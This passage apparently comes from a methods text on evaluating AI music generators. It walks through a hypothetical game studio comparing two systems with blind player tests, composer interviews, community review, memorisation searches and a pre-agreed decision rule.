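The studio first writes down what the music is for. It must suit hours of play without distracting anyone, the studio's composers must be able to edit it, and its release must not cause a legal dispute or justified offence. These requirements rule out some convenient evidence. For example, a track can win votes in an arena because it grabs attention in the first ten seconds, which might make it worse as background music.

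The studio recruits game players, composers who have worked on games, and Brazilian musicians who play the styles in question. It also consults musicians whose recordings are in the generators' training data. The studio's audio director acts as the client and checks whether the music fits each scene.

**Automatic checks.** Each system generates 1,000 tracks. Programs check for distortion, sudden jumps in volume and loops that don't join up. They also measure how quickly the music responds when danger appears, and check that the tracks vary. These checks catch broken tracks but aren't used to choose the winner.

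Musicians whose work is in the training data need different evidence. Modrzejewski and colleagues distinguish three kinds: a data statement describes what went into a model, a memorisation test measures how much of it the model reproduces, and an attribution estimate divides influence among the sources. None can replace the others. The studio asks both developers for data statements and runs its own search for reproduced recordings, and people listen to every track it flags. Kim and colleagues, who audited the MixAudio system in this way, also advise human review for any important decision.

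**Blind comparisons.** Two hundred players each play two chapters of the game, one with music from each system. The studio randomises the order and which system's music goes with which chapter, doesn't mention AI, and afterwards asks which music they would rather have for the rest of the game. If 60 per cent of all players truly preferred one system, a test of this size would detect that preference about four times in five.

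Twenty other players take the game home for two weeks and keep a diary. Half get system A and half get system B.

Twelve composers use both systems to make the same three pieces, comment on a replay of their sessions, and then answer questions. Ten Brazilian musicians hear music from both systems alongside the scenes it accompanies. Two researchers code the interview transcripts separately and compare their codes.

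**Results by group.** The studio reports each group on its own line:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 players, blind choice | 120 prefer A, 80 prefer B |
| 20 players, diaries | 7 of the 10 with A turned the music off, and 2 of the 10 with B |
| 12 composers | 3 prefer A and 9 prefer B, mostly because B supplies each instrument separately |
| 10 Brazilian musicians | 7 object that A uses rhythms from religious ceremonies in fight scenes |
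| Search for reproduced recordings | 3 confirmed in 1,000 tracks from A, none in 1,000 from B |

The diary difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but players with A kept noticing the same short tune, which may explain it. Finding no copies in 1,000 tracks doesn't prove that B never copies, since a system that copied in 3 of every 1,000 tracks would still produce a sample that size with no copies about one time in 20. Whichever system it picks, the studio will have to check every track before release.

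No metric in the plan could have revealed the objection about religious rhythms. The players didn't mention it, and the rhythms might have raised a score for stylistic accuracy.

### Deciding when groups conflict

The players prefer A and the composers prefer B, so the overall winner depends on how the studio averages their votes, and the data don't show which weighting is right. If every person has one vote, A wins with 123 votes out of 212. If each group counts equally, A's share is the average of 60 per cent among players and 25 per cent among composers, or 42.5 per cent, and B wins.

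The studio can instead agree on a rule before it sees any results. One possible rule has three parts:

1. The studio will not release a track that reproduces a recording without a licence, or that uses religious music in a way most of the community reviewers reject, however popular the track is.
2. If the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the players' favourite is above 55 per cent, the studio chooses that system.
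3. Otherwise the composers choose, because they have to work with the system every day.

The interval for A runs from 53 to 67 per cent. This is good evidence that more players prefer A, but not that the majority is large enough to satisfy the rule, so the composers choose B. The rule excludes the diaries because ten players per system are too few, though the diaries make the composers more comfortable with the decision.

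Another studio could reasonably set the threshold at 50 per cent and choose A. The rule reflects how much the game's makers value a small gain for players, and evidence can't settle that. But agreeing on the rule in advance stops the studio from choosing whichever weighting favours the system it already wanted.

The veto in the first part is deliberately limited to stated harms, with reasons, as a compromise. A group that could block anything it disliked would control the whole decision, while a group that can only comment may find that 120 happy players outvote a serious objection. The studio must still decide who speaks for a community, and three of the ten musicians in the example did not object.

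### Cost, small samples and the analyst

Small qualitative studies are fairly cheap to run, although people often complain that qualitative work is too expensive. Sarmento and colleagues gave each of 32 fans a £10 voucher for about an hour, or £320 in total. Barnett and colleagues' sessions add up to 13 hours. Most of the expense is in transcribing and coding, which a developer doesn't have to repeat for every version of a model. She can use interviews to choose her metrics and questions, rely on those for routine work, and interview people again when the system or its users change substantially.

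Small samples are a more serious limitation, though how serious depends on the question. If a problem affects a fifth of composers, the chance that at least one of 12 interviewees has met it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent. If it affects one composer in 20, the chance is only 46 per cent. Twelve interviews will therefore probably reveal a common problem but may miss a rare one. They also give a poor estimate of how common a problem is, so an objection from three of the 12 would not justify writing that "a quarter of composers object". Dadman and colleagues cite the argument that small groups are often unavoidable with specialists such as expert musicians, and that structured qualitative methods suit such groups better than statistics do.

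Critics also object that themes depend on the analyst. A second coder reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since two researchers from the same laboratory may miss the same things. It helps if the researchers publish their code definitions with examples, look for comments that contradict each theme, and show the participants a draft. Numerical studies involve similar choices, such as which embedding to use for Fréchet Audio Distance, but these are easier to overlook because the result is a number.

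Interviews don't produce a ranking, so a customer deciding which of ten systems to buy would do better to start with blind votes from people like her. The lack of a ranking matters less to a developer who already knows that her system came fourth and wants to understand why.

### Unequal power

None of these methods guarantees that the people consulted will have any influence over what happens next. *Redefining Relationships in Music* (2022) found that most of the AI music tools it examined relied on large amounts of recorded audio, and that the musicians who supplied the sounds rarely received credit, payment or exposure. An exception was CoSo, a tool by the company Splice that combined pieces of existing recordings, so it was clear whose work it had used. A company can interview such musicians at length, report their objections accurately and still change nothing, and it may even benefit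 from having consulted them.

Organisers can address this by paying participants, inviting them to help write the purpose and the decision rule, and publishing a response to each major request, including the ones they refuse. Row and Fazekas's interviews changed the model, which is better evidence of influence than a list of themes would be. Lerch's consortium could go further, because a benchmark that musicians helped to govern would not belong to any one developer. But large companies can afford to send staff to every meeting and most musicians can't, so the consortium would need to reserve seats for musicians and pay them to attend.
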